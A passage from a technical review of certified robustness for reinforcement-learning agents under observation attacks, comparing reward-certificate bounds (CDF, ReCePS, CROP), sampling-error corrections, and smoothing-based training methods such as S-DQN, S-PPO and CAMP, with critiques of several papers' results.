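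With two actions, as in CartPole, an altered step swaps their probabilities, so the agent plays its original choice with probability e instead of 1 − e. The likelihood ratio changes in the same way at every altered step, so it does not matter which steps the attacker picks. The random replacement must come after the attacker's change, because it does not affect an attacker who can overwrite the final command to the motor.

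The certificate also covers an attacker who replaces up to K observations with anything, as long as the agent sees only one frame at a time. Such an attack can at most change the chosen action in K steps.

*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* tested this in CartPole with e = 0.16 and e = 0.3, for up to ten altered actions. The attacker altered an action when the gap in value between the best and worst actions exceeded a threshold. The agent with more randomness was more robust.

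The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows how strong such certificates can be. The table gives the guaranteed probability, under attack, of an event that happens in 99% of episodes without an attack, such as keeping the pole up for 200 steps. No sound certificate that uses only the 99% figure, e and K can guarantee a higher probability.

| Altered actions | e = 0.16 | e = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
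| 5 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.37 |

At e = 0.16, the guarantee is almost gone once an attacker alters ten of the 200 actions. Raising e to 0.3 makes the guarantee much stronger, but the agent then pushes the cart the wrong way in 30% of its steps even without an attack.

In the experiments, the agent replaced its choice with the worst action, while the theorem assumes it picks at random among all the other actions. These are the same in CartPole, which has only two actions. In a game with three actions, an agent that plays only the best or the worst never plays the third, so the method cannot certify anything against an attacker who forces the third action. The commands in the repository set the observation noise to zero for these tests, so the certificates do not cover small perturbations of every observation.

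## Which reward bound is tighter, and why

The reward bounds for single-draw policies all use the same two inputs, the returns of noisy episodes without an attacker and the ratio B/σ of the episode budget to the noise scale. For CROP's bounds, B = ε√H. The bounds can therefore be compared on a single agent, first with exact probabilities and then with a limited number of test episodes.

### With unlimited samples

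The table gives the mean return that each method guarantees for an agent that wins 95% of its noisy episodes, when the win rate is known exactly. A win has a return of 1 and a loss has a return of 0.

| Bound on the mean return | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 1.5σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDF bound | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| ReCePS, hockey-stick with the best λ | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| ReCePS, Rényi with β = 2 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
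| ReCePS, total variation | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| CROP's expectation bound with L halved | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| CROP's expectation bound as published | 0.55 | 0.15 | none |

The expectation bound falls by 0.80 for every unit of B/σ. The CDF bound for this agent at first falls by only 0.10 per unit, because few noise samples lie near the boundary between winning and losing.

CROP's expectation bound is loose because of its Lipschitz constant. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* suggests that CROP's bound is weak because it concentrates on per-step perturbations, but the table uses the same episode budget for all methods, and the expectation bound is still much looser.

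### The percentile bound is the CDF bound at one level

CROP's percentile bound guarantees a median return of 1 for all three budgets, and up to B = 1.64σ. This does not make it tighter than the bounds in the table, even though it looks stronger, because a median of 1 only means that the agent wins at least half of its episodes. For the same agent, the guaranteed 5th percentile is 0 under any attack, however small.

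Both bounds come from the same inequality. Without an attack, the return reaches the lower percentile p′ in CROP's formula with probability at least 1 − p′, and an attack can't reduce this probability below 1 − p. The CDF bound applies the inequality at every level. Since the mean of a distribution is the average of all its percentiles, the CDF bound on the mean is the average of all the percentile bounds.

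The CartPole agent from the earlier sections shows this at B = σ. Its guaranteed return is 200 for the best 44% of the percentiles, 100 for the next 30% and 20 for the remaining 26%. The average is 123, the same as before. Wu and colleagues consider the median's resistance to outliers an advantage, but in a safety test the outliers may be the crashes.

### Can ReCePS beat the CDF bound?

The ReCePS paper claims that its bounds are at least as tight as those of Kumar and colleagues, and supports this with a derivation and experiments. It argues that splitting the return into thresholds loses information that optimising directly over the returns keeps.

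The derivation starts by expressing a threshold-based certificate as a ReCePS problem with the hockey-stick divergence. Each threshold g_i contributes a term f*(…), weighted by the probability H(g_i) that the return reaches g_i. Jensen's inequality then allows the weighted sum to be moved inside f*. A convex function's value at a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of its values, so this step can only raise the bound. The derivation equates the result with the ReCePS objective, and its conclusion is that ReCePS is at least as tight.

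This argument has a gap because Jensen's inequality needs weights that add up to 1, and the probabilities H(g_i) do not. Suppose an agent's return is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. The return reaches the thresholds 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 1, 0.95 and 0.80, which add up to 2.75. The probabilities of the exact returns do add up to 1, but with those weights the expression is already the ReCePS objective before the inequality is applied. Applying it would then replace the random return with its mean, so the bound would ignore how much the returns vary. The derivation also never shows that its starting expression equals the CDF bound.

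A direct comparison gives the opposite result. Let p be the probability of reaching some threshold without an attack. The CDF bound guarantees Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ) under attack. Plotted against p, this is a curve that bends upwards. The hockey-stick divergence with parameter λ ≥ 1 and limit D guarantees only

1 − D − λ(1 − p),

which is a straight line with slope λ. It touches the curve at one point and lies below it everywhere else. If the lowest possible return is 0, adding up this line over all thresholds from 0 to κ gives the ReCePS bound for that κ. ReCePS thus uses one line for all thresholds, while the CDF bound uses the curve itself.

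For the agent with returns 0, 1 and 2, at B = σ, the two methods compare as follows.

| Method | Guaranteed P(return ≥ 1) | Guaranteed P(return = 2) | Certified mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDF bound | 0.74 | 0.44 | 1.18 |
| Hockey-stick, λ = 3.14 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 1.01 |
| Hockey-stick, λ = 1.92 (best) | 0.70 | 0.42 | 1.12 |
| Hockey-stick, λ = 1.41 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 1.09 |

The line touches the curve at the first threshold when λ = 3.14 and at the second when λ = 1.41. No single λ makes it touch at both, so the best ReCePS bound is 1.12. A win-or-lose return has only one threshold, which is why the two methods give the same bounds in the first table.

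No other method can certify more than 1.18 either if it uses only the distribution of returns and B/σ. As with the CartPole agent, a one-step game attains the bound. The return is 2 if the noise in the first number of the observation is below 0.84σ, 1 if it is between 0.84σ and 1.64σ, and 0 if it is higher. An attacker who adds σ to that number lowers the mean return to 1.18, so a certificate of 1.19 would be false in this game.

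The same attack is the worst for both thresholds because the outcomes with a return of 2 form a half-space inside the half-space of outcomes with a return of at least 1. The two boundaries are parallel, so the same shift lowers both probabilities the most. The construction works for any distribution of returns.

ReCePS treats the agent and the environment as a black box, so a sound version has to give the same bound for this game as for a Freeway agent with the same returns.

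### What could explain the measured advantage

ReCePS nevertheless gives tighter bounds in the experiments. The paper compares the two bounds at 99% confidence, using noise scales of 0.2 and 0.4 and budgets up to 1.0 in CartPole, and noise scales of 0.03 and 0.05 and budgets up to 0.4 in Freeway. It reports tighter bounds for ReCePS as the budget grows, especially in Freeway, and a smaller advantage at the larger noise scales.

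A coarse set of thresholds could weaken the baseline. If the CDF bound in the example above used only the threshold 2, it would drop from 1.18 to 0.87 and fall below the ReCePS bound. But returns in CartPole and Freeway are whole numbers, so using one threshold per whole number loses nothing. That takes 200 thresholds in CartPole and only a few in Freeway.

The treatment of sampling error is a less likely cause. Kumar and colleagues describe a uniform confidence band, which lowers every probability by √(ln(2/α)/(2m)) for m episodes. With 10,000 episodes and 99% confidence, the reduction is 0.016. ReCePS uses Hoeffding's inequality, which subtracts the same amount from its line at every threshold. So if both methods use the same episodes, the CDF bound is still at least as high, even if the tester tunes λ on them. A separate binomial bound at each of 200 thresholds would lower probabilities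 near one half by 0.019 instead of 0.016, a difference too small to matter much.

There are also possible errors that would make the ReCePS values too high:

- The solver may have used the lowest recorded return instead of the lowest possible one. If all 10,000 episodes are wins, it then certifies 1 for any budget. With a known minimum of 0, ReCePS certifies 0.55 at B = 2σ and 99% confidence, the same as the CDF bound with a uniform band.
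- The printed algorithm takes the perturbation bound as its input and inserts it where the limit D on the divergence belongs. For Freeway with σ = 0.05 and a budget of 0.2, the correct limit for total variation is 0.95, not 0.2. An agent with a return of 3 in every episode would get a certified mean of 2.4. The highest sound value from 10,000 episodes is 0.74.
- The two methods may have used different noise scales, given the doubled CartPole value in the README of the *ReCePS* repository. If only one method used 0.2 where the other used 0.1, an event with probability 0.95 would keep a guaranteed probability of 0.87 instead of 0.74 at B = 0.1.

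The missing conversion to D would fit the reported pattern. The ReCePS bound would then change too little with the noise scale, so its apparent advantage would be largest where σ is small, as in Freeway, and would shrink as σ grows. This is not proof that the conversion was left out, because the paper also explains that the hockey-stick divergence depends on the Euclidean norm of the attack, and the printed symbol may be shorthand. The paper attributes the shrinking advantage to returns varying more under stronger noise, which makes the averages less accurate. A simpler reason is that B/σ falls as σ grows, which brings all sound bounds closer to the return without an attack.

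In the Freeway plots, the largest budget is 0.4, which makes B/σ 8 for one agent and 13 for the other. Even if all of 10,000 episodes succeeded, a sound certificate at B = 8σ would guarantee a success probability of only about one in a million. A certified mean visibly above zero at that budget would therefore be wrong.

The repository's documentation does not answer the question, because it omits the thresholds, the confidence method and the conversion from budget to divergence. The README lists scripts that generate the certificates and a notebook that plots the results. Some of the training and attack code comes from Kumar and colleagues, according to the README. Running both formulas on the same list of returns would answer the question.

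ReCePS has little advantage in running time either. In CartPole, it takes 0.016 seconds per budget, while the CDF bound takes 0.039 seconds. In Freeway, both take 0.03 seconds. These times are negligible compared with the minutes or hours needed to play the test episodes.

Later papers use both methods. Wang and colleagues certify the mean return with the CDF bound, and Li and colleagues certify the exponential utility with a two-sample procedure like the one in ReCePS. With Gaussian noise, the same limit applies to the second certificate. The utility rises with the return, so no sound certificate based only on the sampled utilities can exceed the one from the shifted distribution.

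### How sampling error changes the comparison

With a limited number of episodes, the choice of confidence method can matter more than the choice of certificate. Suppose the agent succeeds in all 10,000 test episodes. At 95% confidence, the uniform band gives a lower bound of 0.986 on its success probability, and an exact binomial bound gives 0.9997. The difference is small, but at B = 2σ the first bound certifies a success probability of 0.58 and the second 0.92.

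The band is wider than necessary here because its width is the same everywhere, while the sampling error of an observed share is largest near one half and very small near 0 and 1. Φ⁻¹ is also steepest near 0 and 1, so it magnifies the excess margin most for good agents, whose success rates are close to 1. The difference is smaller for less successful agents.

| Successes in 10,000 episodes | Certified at B = 2σ, no sampling error | Exact binomial bound | Uniform band |
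|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 9,900 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 9,500 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Kumar and colleagues use the two-sided form of the band, although a lower bound on the mean needs only one side. The one-sided form would raise 0.58 to only 0.60.

The band's advantage is that it covers all thresholds at once. A binomial bound covers only one, so a tester who uses 200 of them has to divide the permitted error among them to account for multiple testing. For the 200 survival probabilities in CartPole, Kumar and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson bounds, the standard exact binomial bounds, each with an error probability of 0.025%, so the total error probability is at most 5%.

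Even after this correction, the binomial bounds can be much tighter than the band. If all 10,000 episodes last 200 steps, the binomial bounds certify a mean return of 175 at B = 2σ, while the band certifies 117. Kumar and colleagues found only a slight improvement in their experiment. One likely reason is that noisy agents do not survive every episode. The corrected binomial bounds are tighter than the band only for survival probabilities above about 0.81 or below about 0.19.

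Using fewer thresholds can tighten the bound further. Surviving to step 200 implies surviving to every earlier step, so a single binomial bound on reaching step 200 also covers the 199 earlier steps. For the perfect agent, this certifies a mean return of 185. Five thresholds would certify 181, but an agent that often fails early would lose less of its return between thresholds than it would with one. The tester has to fix the thresholds before seeing the test results, for example by choosing them from a separate sample of 1,000 episodes. ReCePS already splits its episodes this way.

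### Errors over many time steps

Action certificates are also subject to multiple testing, and the number of tests grows while the agent is in use, because an agent that computes a certified radius for each observation runs a new test at every step. A reward certificate involves one test before deployment and, if it holds, covers every later episode from the same environment.

With the 0.1% error probability that Cohen and colleagues use for images, the chance that at least one of 200 radii is wrong can be as high as 18%. A wrong radius removes the guarantee for that state, but it does not mean an attack succeeds.

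Dividing the total error among all decisions, as in CROP-LoRE's search, solves this but loosens the bounds moderately. Even for a million decisions, with 10,000 samples per state and a total error of 5%, the correction for CROP's averages is only 2.9% of the value range. For a unanimous vote with two actions, the largest possible radius falls from 3.43σ to 2.93σ. The agent's operator must set the number of decisions in advance or reserve a smaller share of the error for each later decision.

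The same problem arises when a tester compares several versions of an agent. If the tester certifies agents at five noise scales with 95% confidence each and reports only the best result, the error probability can be as high as 25%. Testing each agent at 99% confidence brings it back to at most 5%. Changing the attack budget requires no such correction if the certificate uses the same confidence bounds on the unattacked probabilities, because whether those bounds hold does not depend on the budget.

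### The cost of larger budgets

The number of episodes needed rises steeply with the certified budget. The table shows how many episodes in a row an agent has to win before an exact binomial bound certifies a 50% win rate under attack at 95% confidence. The times are based on the 1.36 seconds per episode that Kumar and colleagues measured for Freeway.

| Episode budget | Consecutive wins needed | Time at 1.36 seconds per episode |
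|---|---|---|
| σ | 18 | 24 seconds |
| 2σ | 131 | 3 minutes |
| 3σ | 2,218 | 50 minutes |
| 4σ | about 94,600 | 36 hours |

At B = 4σ, the attack can raise the probability of a failure from 0.00003 to one half, so a 50% certificate requires enough tests to show that failures are rarer than 0.00003. Faster computers therefore extend the certified budget only slowly. An agent whose true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 episodes cannot reach a 50% certificate at 4σ with any number of tests.

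Certifying a small budget often takes far fewer than 10,000 episodes. A tester can stop as soon as the certificate reaches its target by using a confidence sequence, which holds at all sample sizes simultaneously. An ordinary confidence bound becomes invalid if the tester checks it repeatedly and stops at a favourable moment.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) measured the time saved for image classifiers. Standard smoothing with 100,000 samples took 9.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on an A100 graphics card. Voracek's method, which uses betting-based confidence sequences, took 1.2 seconds. It correctly classified and certified 40.9% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 41.4% for standard smoothing. For an averaged policy with the same network and sample size, a 200-step episode would take 33 minutes of computation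 with standard smoothing and 4 minutes with Voracek's method.

Lin and colleagues propose a faster method that runs the network only once. It approximates the network's response to noise with a linear function and derives an approximate distribution of class probabilities. It then draws its samples from this distribution, which takes 0.7 seconds per image. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer that might control a robot, the method reduced the time for a compact network from 691 seconds to 1.4 seconds.

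The faster method loses the guarantee because its confidence bound covers the error from sampling the approximate distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the network's real behaviour under noise. Lin and colleagues prove that this difference is small when the network's outputs vary little under noise, but their results suggest that this condition can fail badly. For a network trained without noise and smoothed at σ = 0.5, real sampling gave a certified accuracy of 8.4% at radius zero, while the approximation gave 85.4%. Most of the approximation's certificates therefore cannot hold for the smoothed network. A reward bound built on such an approximation could also be too high.

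### What more information can add

A certificate can improve on the CDF bound only if it uses information about the agent or the environment besides the returns. CROP-LoRE does this by searching the game. Its Freeway certificate for RadialRL with σ = 0.75 covered a per-step budget of 1.2 over 200 steps.

For a single-draw policy, this attack corresponds to an episode budget of 1.2 × √200 ≈ 17, or 23σ. No certificate based on 10,000 returns gives a useful guarantee at that level. Even if the 1.2 covers a stack of four frames, so that each frame can change by only 0.6, the episode budget is still 11σ. CROP-LoRE certifies an averaged policy instead, but its bound can be far stronger than the CDF bound when the attacker has a per-step budget and CROP-LoRE's search is feasible.

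Knowing that pixel values lie between 0 and 1 does not improve the CDF bound at the budgets in these experiments. The one-step game that attains the bound requires only one number that can move by B, and a grey pixel with the value 0.5 can change by 0.2 and still be valid. A restriction on the attacker helps only if it rules out such shifts.

The agent could also use this knowledge when it adds noise, either by moving impossible noisy observations back into the permitted range or by discarding them and drawing again. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the usual certificate applies unchanged when the agent moves observations back, because this is a fixed step after the noise, like another layer of the network. It also shows that discarding observations changes the distribution of the noise, and that the change depends on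 where the attacker has moved the noise's centre.

If the set of permitted observations is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the usual formula still gives a valid bound when its probabilities are calculated among the retained samples. Limiting each pixel to a range produces a convex set. Convexity alone does not strengthen the guarantee, because the space of all observations is also convex and the usual bound is already tight there. A particular narrow set might allow a tighter bound, but finding it would require a separate calculation.

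For other sets the formula can fail. Khilji and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with σ = 1 and a filter that keeps only noisy values below −1 or above 1, where the network is confident. The classifier labels retained values below −1 "left" and those above 1 "right". At a true value of −0.1, 57.6% of the retained samples are labeled "left". With this share, the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the majority label changes at zero, only 0.1 away.

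The mistake is leaving the discarded samples out of the count. If they stay in the denominator, 18.4% of all samples are retained and vote "left", and 13.6% are retained and vote "right". With these probabilities, the formula gives a radius of exactly 0.1. An agent that redraws its noise until it is confident could lead to the same error. Khilji and colleagues also prove a Rényi divergence certificate that can use the shares among retained samples if the spread of those samples stays within a known limit.

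In experiments by Khilji and colleagues, filtering did not beat ordinary smoothing. The first test used a non-convex filter on 2,000 images from the CIFAR-10.2 data set. At a radius of 0.2, the number of images correctly classified and certified was 948 with ordinary smoothing, 892 with the Rényi certificate and the filter, and 725 with the count that includes discarded samples. At a radius of 0.5, the numbers were 529, 381 and 0, in the same order. The second test used a published classifier that discards samples with a confidence below 0.9. At a radius of 0.5, the incorrect formula gave a certified accuracy of 60%, compared with 32% for the sound count and 39% for ordinary smoothing. A separate search of 128 images confirmed 12 cases in which the answer changed inside the radius given by the incorrect formula.

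They extend the method to whole episodes using the adaptive result of Smith and Thakurta, and test it on SafetyPointGoal2, a simulated navigation task with hazards. For three controllers with two settings each, the certified probability of avoiding all safety costs stayed above 0.5 for total shifts of up to 0.02. These are shifts in the centre of the random proposals from which the system selects, not in the observations. A certificate against observation attacks would also need a proven limit on how far a change in the observation can move that centre.

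## Training smoothed agents and attacking them

Every certificate above depends on how the agent behaves under noise. If noise makes the agent perform badly, the guarantee still holds, but the agent is not useful. Training can prevent this, and since 2024 several groups have designed training methods specifically for smoothed agents.

### What noise does to an agent trained without it

Sun and colleagues took DQN agents trained with four existing methods and turned each into an averaged policy only at test time. They used σ = 0.1 in Pong and Freeway and σ = 0.05 in RoadRunner. They normalized returns so that 0 means losing every point in Pong or scoring nothing in the other two games, and 1 means a perfect score in Pong or a standard DQN's return in the other two. The table gives the average normalized return over the three games without an attack. WocaR trains the agent to improve an estimate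 of its worst-case return.

| Training method | No noise | Noise at test time only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| SA-MDP | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| RadialRL | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| WocaR | 0.87 | 0.25 |

In Pong, all four smoothed agents lost by about 21 to 0. In Freeway, all four averaged 22.2 despite having different networks, probably because they walk forward whatever they see. An agent that does this in Freeway and scores nothing in the other games has a normalized return of 0.22, so results near that value indicate complete failure.

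Agents for continuous control tolerate noise much better. Smoothing at test time lowered standard PPO's average on the Walker and Hopper robots from 0.87 to 0.78.

Kumar and colleagues trained their agents with noise, contrary to Sun and colleagues' statement that earlier work smoothed agents only at test time. The collapse in the table therefore does not apply to Kumar and colleagues' agents.

### S-DQN: a denoiser in front of a fixed network

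S-DQN keeps an existing Q-network unchanged and puts a denoiser D in front of it, a second network that tries to recover the original observation from the noisy one. Training repeats two steps:

1. The agent adds noise z to its observation s and takes the action with the highest value Q(D(s + z), a), or sometimes a random action to explore. It stores s, the action a, the reward r and the next observation s′, all without noise.
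2. The training program draws a batch of stored steps, adds fresh noise to each s, and adjusts D to reduce a weighted sum of two losses.

The reconstruction loss measures how well D restores the N numbers in the observation:

L_R = (1/N) · ‖D(s + z) − s‖².

The temporal difference loss measures whether the Q-network still gives the right value to the restored observation. It uses the error

η = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(D(s + z), a),

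where the maximum is over the next action a′. The loss is η²/2 if |η| is below 1 and |η| − ½ otherwise, which limits the influence of large errors. The next observation s′ carries no noise, so the target stays accurate.

The second loss helps because L_R weights all pixels equally. If a denoiser erased the ball in Pong, which covers only a few pixels, L_R would hardly increase, but the Q-values would be wrong.

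Without the denoiser, S-DQN scored −21 in Pong and 0 in Freeway. Wang and colleagues did train DQNs on noisy frames in Freeway and one-round Pong, but they used 10 million steps, while S-DQN trains for only 300,000 frames, which takes about 12 hours. The denoiser therefore probably helps by speeding up training.

In Pong, voting over 5 noisy copies at test time was enough to score 20.4, at 0.009 seconds per step. Using 100 copies raised the score to 21.0 and the time to 0.115 seconds per step.

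### S-PPO: collecting experience with the smoothed policy

S-PPO trains the policy itself under noise, without a denoiser. A PPO policy outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the action. S-PPO computes both for many noisy copies of the observation, takes the median of each, and draws the action from a Gaussian distribution with these medians as its mean and standard deviation. The agent therefore collects all its experience with the smoothed policy π̃.

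The update uses the standard PPO loss with π̃ in place of the ordinary policy:

L = −E[min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c)·A)], with ρ = π̃(a|s)/π̃_old(a|s).

Here A measures how much better the action turned out than expected. Clipping keeps ρ between 1 − c and 1 + c so that no single update changes the policy much. At test time, the agent plays the median of the means, without the random draw. The median is less sensitive to outliers than the average, which matters when there are few samples.

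### Attacks that account for the noise

An ordinary PGD attack on S-DQN searches for a perturbation δ that makes Q(D(s + δ), ·) favour another action, but the agent acts on s + δ + z, where z is the smoothing noise. A perturbation just large enough to change the network's choice without noise may change few of the votes, and the gradient at the noise-free point may differ substantially from the gradient under noise. The denoiser makes this mismatch worse because it was trained only on noisy inputs. If the attack is weak for these reasons, the agent will appear more robust than it is.

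The Smoothed Attack of Sun and colleagues draws new noise z at every iteration and follows the gradient that lowers

log(exp Q(D(s + δ + z), a*) / Σ_a exp Q(D(s + δ + z), a)),

where a* is the action the smoothed agent would choose without an attack. Because the noise changes each time, the final δ has to work against many noise samples.

The next table shows its effect on S-DQN with a standard network, when the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.05. In the PA-AD attack, a learned attacker decides how to push the agent's action, and a gradient step finds the perturbation.

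| Attack | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 34.0 | 47,480 |
| PGD | 19.4 | 32.0 | 17,740 |
| PGD with noise | 18.4 | 6.6 | 0 |
| PA-AD | 19.4 | 19.8 | 0 |
| PA-AD with noise | 18.6 | 13.0 | 0 |

In Freeway, ordinary PGD barely changes the agent's score, while the noise-aware version reduces it to 6.6, far below the 22 points of an agent that probably ignores the screen. The score in Pong hardly changes. Each figure is an average over only five episodes, but the difference in Freeway is much larger than the variation between episodes.

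For S-PPO, adding noise to the attack made no consistent difference, possibly because policies trained under noise respond to a perturbation in much the same way with or without noise. In Walker, all four attacks became slightly weaker. PA-AD, for example, reduced the return to 1,224 with noise and 1,077 without it.

### Clean, attacked and certified returns

With the denoiser, all four networks recover roughly the return they had without noise. The table uses the same normalized scale, with attacks of up to 0.05 per pixel. The attacks on smoothed agents take the noise into account.

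| Network | S-DQN, no attack | No noise, attacked | Noise at test time only, attacked | S-DQN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| SA-MDP | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| RadialRL | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| WocaR | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.59 |

Without a denoiser, the SA-MDP, RadialRL and WocaR agents all score about 0.22, which is the score for complete failure. S-DQN works best on a network that has already been trained for robustness.

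A larger noise scale σ can still make the agent more robust but lower its score without an attack. In Freeway, S-DQN on a standard network with σ = 0.1 scored 34 without an attack and 6.6 under the strongest noise-aware PGD attack. With σ = 0.15, it scored 26.4 and 20.2.

In continuous control, S-PPO combined with the SA-MDP penalty gave the best worst-case result. This agent averaged 0.84 without an attack and 0.60 under the strongest of four attacks. An agent trained with the same penalty but without smoothing averaged 0.80 and 0.27, and smoothing that agent only at test time gave 0.74 and 0.26. PPO results vary greatly between training runs, so Sun and colleagues trained each agent 15 times and reported the median agent.

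Their certified returns are percentile bounds on the median, computed from 1,000 noisy episodes. The Atari rows below are for RadialRL networks, and the robot rows are for PPO with the SA-MDP penalty.

| Task | Per-step budget | Episode budget | Trained with smoothing | Noise at test time only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.005 | 2.5σ | 18 | −21 |
| Freeway | 0.005 | 2.5σ | 28 | 19 |
| RoadRunner | 0.002 | 2σ | 29,400 | 5,497 |
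| Walker | 0.01 | 1.6σ | 4,420 | 1,839 |
| Hopper | 0.01 | 1.6σ | 2,661 | 1,212 |

Training with smoothing did not help everywhere. For WocaR agents in Hopper, it lowered the certified return from 1,473 to 1,360.

The published RoadRunner bounds for episode budgets of 3σ, 4σ and 5σ are not valid certificates, because 1,000 episodes support a 95% percentile bound on the median only up to about 2.75σ. The published procedure corrects for sampling error before shifting the percentile, but not when it reads the shifted percentile from the sample. For S-DQN on a standard network, it gives 18,067 at 4σ and 18,001 at 5σ. Both appear to be almost exactly the lowest return in the sample, which does not depend on the budget. At 2.5σ, the error is small, but the Pong and Freeway bounds may be slightly too high.

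### What the gap between certificate and attack reveals

For any agent and budget, the true worst-case return lies between the certified return and the return under the strongest known attack. If the certificate guarantees 100 and an attack leaves a return of 150, the worst case may be anywhere from 100 to 150. A better attack can lower the upper bound, but no attack can show that the certificate is loose, because a stronger one may exist. If the two bounds are equal, as in Wu and colleagues' Freeway searches, the worst case is known exactly. If the attacked return is clearly below the certified one, either the certificate or the test contains an error.

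This reasoning requires the same agent, statistic and budget for both figures, and the experiments on S-DQN differ in all three. The certificates cover the median return of single-draw policies, whereas the attack tests report the mean return of averaged policies. The budgets also differ greatly, since changing every pixel of one 84 by 84 frame by 0.05 gives a Euclidean norm of 0.05 × 84 = 4.2, which is 840 times the largest certified per-step budget of 0.005. The drop to 6.6 in Freeway therefore neither contradicts the certified return of 28 or 29 nor shows how loose that bound is.

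Wang and colleagues used comparable Euclidean episode budgets for their certificates and attacks, and the attacked returns were higher than the certified ones. They explain that the certificate covers the worst possible attack, while their attacks use the budget from the first step onward instead of saving it for the steps where it does most harm. The attack objective they print contains no noise, which may also contribute to the gap. If the agents added noise during these tests, a noise-aware attack might have lowered their returns further.

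### CAMP: training for a larger certified radius

CAMP, the method of Wang and colleagues, trains a DQN to have a higher certified return. The obvious objective would be the largest episode budget B at which the CDF bound still guarantees some target return ξ. But B has no simple formula and normally has to be found by search, so a training program cannot follow its gradient. Wang and colleagues replace it with a budget based on the mean return m under noise:

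B = σ · [Φ⁻¹((m − J_min)/(J_max − J_min)) − Φ⁻¹((ξ − J_min)/(J_max − J_min))].

This formula is also a sound certificate. It follows from the CDF bound because the curve Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ) is convex, so its average over all thresholds is at least its value at the average probability. For the earlier CartPole agent at B = σ, it guarantees 114, against 123 for the CDF bound and 16 for CROP's expectation bound.

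To keep m high under attack, the agent should rarely change its action, and the certified radius in each state grows with the gap between the two highest Q-values. CAMP therefore penalizes small gaps with the loss

λ · max(0, κ − [Q(s + z, a₁) − Q(s + z, a₂)]),

where a₁ and a₂ are the two best actions, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and κ is the range of Q-values in the current batch.

Adding this loss to ordinary Q-learning made training unstable. Q-learning uses the highest Q-value in the next state as part of its target, so pushing up the best action's value also pushes up later targets, and the values become too high. CAMP avoids this by training two networks:

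- The reference network learns Q-values from noisy observations in the usual way.
- The primary network learns to prefer the same actions as the reference network while keeping a large gap between its two best actions. It does not have to reproduce the reference network's values.

The gap penalty applies only where the reference network also ranks a₁ above a₂. In the Atari games, Wang and colleagues trained the reference network for 10 million steps, copied it, and trained the copy for another million. They then certified the primary network with the CDF bound, using 10,000 noisy episodes. This certificate remains sound even if flaws in the training objective make the agent worse.

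CAMP achieved higher certified returns than ordinary training on noisy observations at every noise scale in CartPole and Highway. Its gains in the Atari games Pong, Freeway and Bank Heist were smaller. Training with CAMP took about twice as long in most tasks, for example 27.9 hours instead of 12.7 for one-round Pong on an H100 graphics card. CAMP works only with discrete actions, and Wang and colleagues did not compare it with S-DQN.

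The evidence that wider Q-value gaps caused the improvement is weaker. Wang and colleagues report that the smallest gap over 10,000 CartPole episodes was 0 for ordinary training and at most 0.0002 for CAMP. A gap that small gives practically no certified radius. CAMP also learned faster than ordinary training when the noise was strong, so some of its advantage may come from better learning.

### Training methods from 2026

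Li and colleagues train agents to avoid variable returns. Their objective is the exponential utility

(1/β) · ln E[exp(βR)], with β < 0,

which for small β is approximately the mean return plus β/2 times its variance. A more negative β penalizes variation more heavily. In Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine replacement problem, such training generally raised the certified lower bounds, especially at large budgets. Too much risk aversion lowered them again because the agents became overly cautious.

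The bell-curve formula for the CDF bound, m − s·B/σ, predicts this pattern. An agent with a mean return of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 has a certified return of 80 at B = σ and 60 at B = 2σ. A more cautious agent with a mean of 95 and a standard deviation of 10 has certified returns of 85 and 75 at the same values of B. If the mean falls too far, the lower standard deviation no longer makes up for it.

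The size of the reported gains is uncertain. In Lunar Lander, the noise scale is 0.05 and the budgets go up to 1, or 20σ. At that budget, a sound certificate based on sampled returns can guarantee almost nothing. The printed formula for the bound on the hockey-stick divergence is also correct only for σ = 0.5. For σ = 0.05, a budget of 0.1 and λ = 2, it gives 0.007 instead of 0.57. If the experiments used this formula, the certified values are too high. Li and colleagues describe their work as the first to improve agents' certificates through training, but S-DQN and CAMP came earlier.

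*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* uses PPO to train a policy shared by four robots, and adds a loss on the certified radius. The loss comes from MACER, a method for training classifiers, and penalizes states whose radius is below a target. In the worst of 21 attack settings, the success rate rose from 59.2% with adversarial training alone to 77.5% with the added loss. The mean certified radius rose only from 0.139 to 0.141.

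The radius loss may not explain the gain, because the second agent also had 50,000 extra training steps, more attacked inputs and a stronger incentive to explore. As printed, the loss also depends on vote counts, which stay the same when the network changes slightly, so it provides no useful gradient. The code may use smoother probabilities instead.

The version with the mean radius of 0.207 mentioned earlier learned from recordings of an already trained agent. Its success rate without attacks was only 57.5%, which the paper attributes to it reaching states that were missing from the recordings. S-DQN and S-PPO avoid this problem by collecting experience with the noisy agent.

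Adding noise without suitable training remains an unreliable defence. In *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark of attacks and defences, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 only partly reduced the damage in Lunar Lander. Averaging over time worked better there, but it is not randomized smoothing and provides no certificate.

### Noise scales that vary with the input

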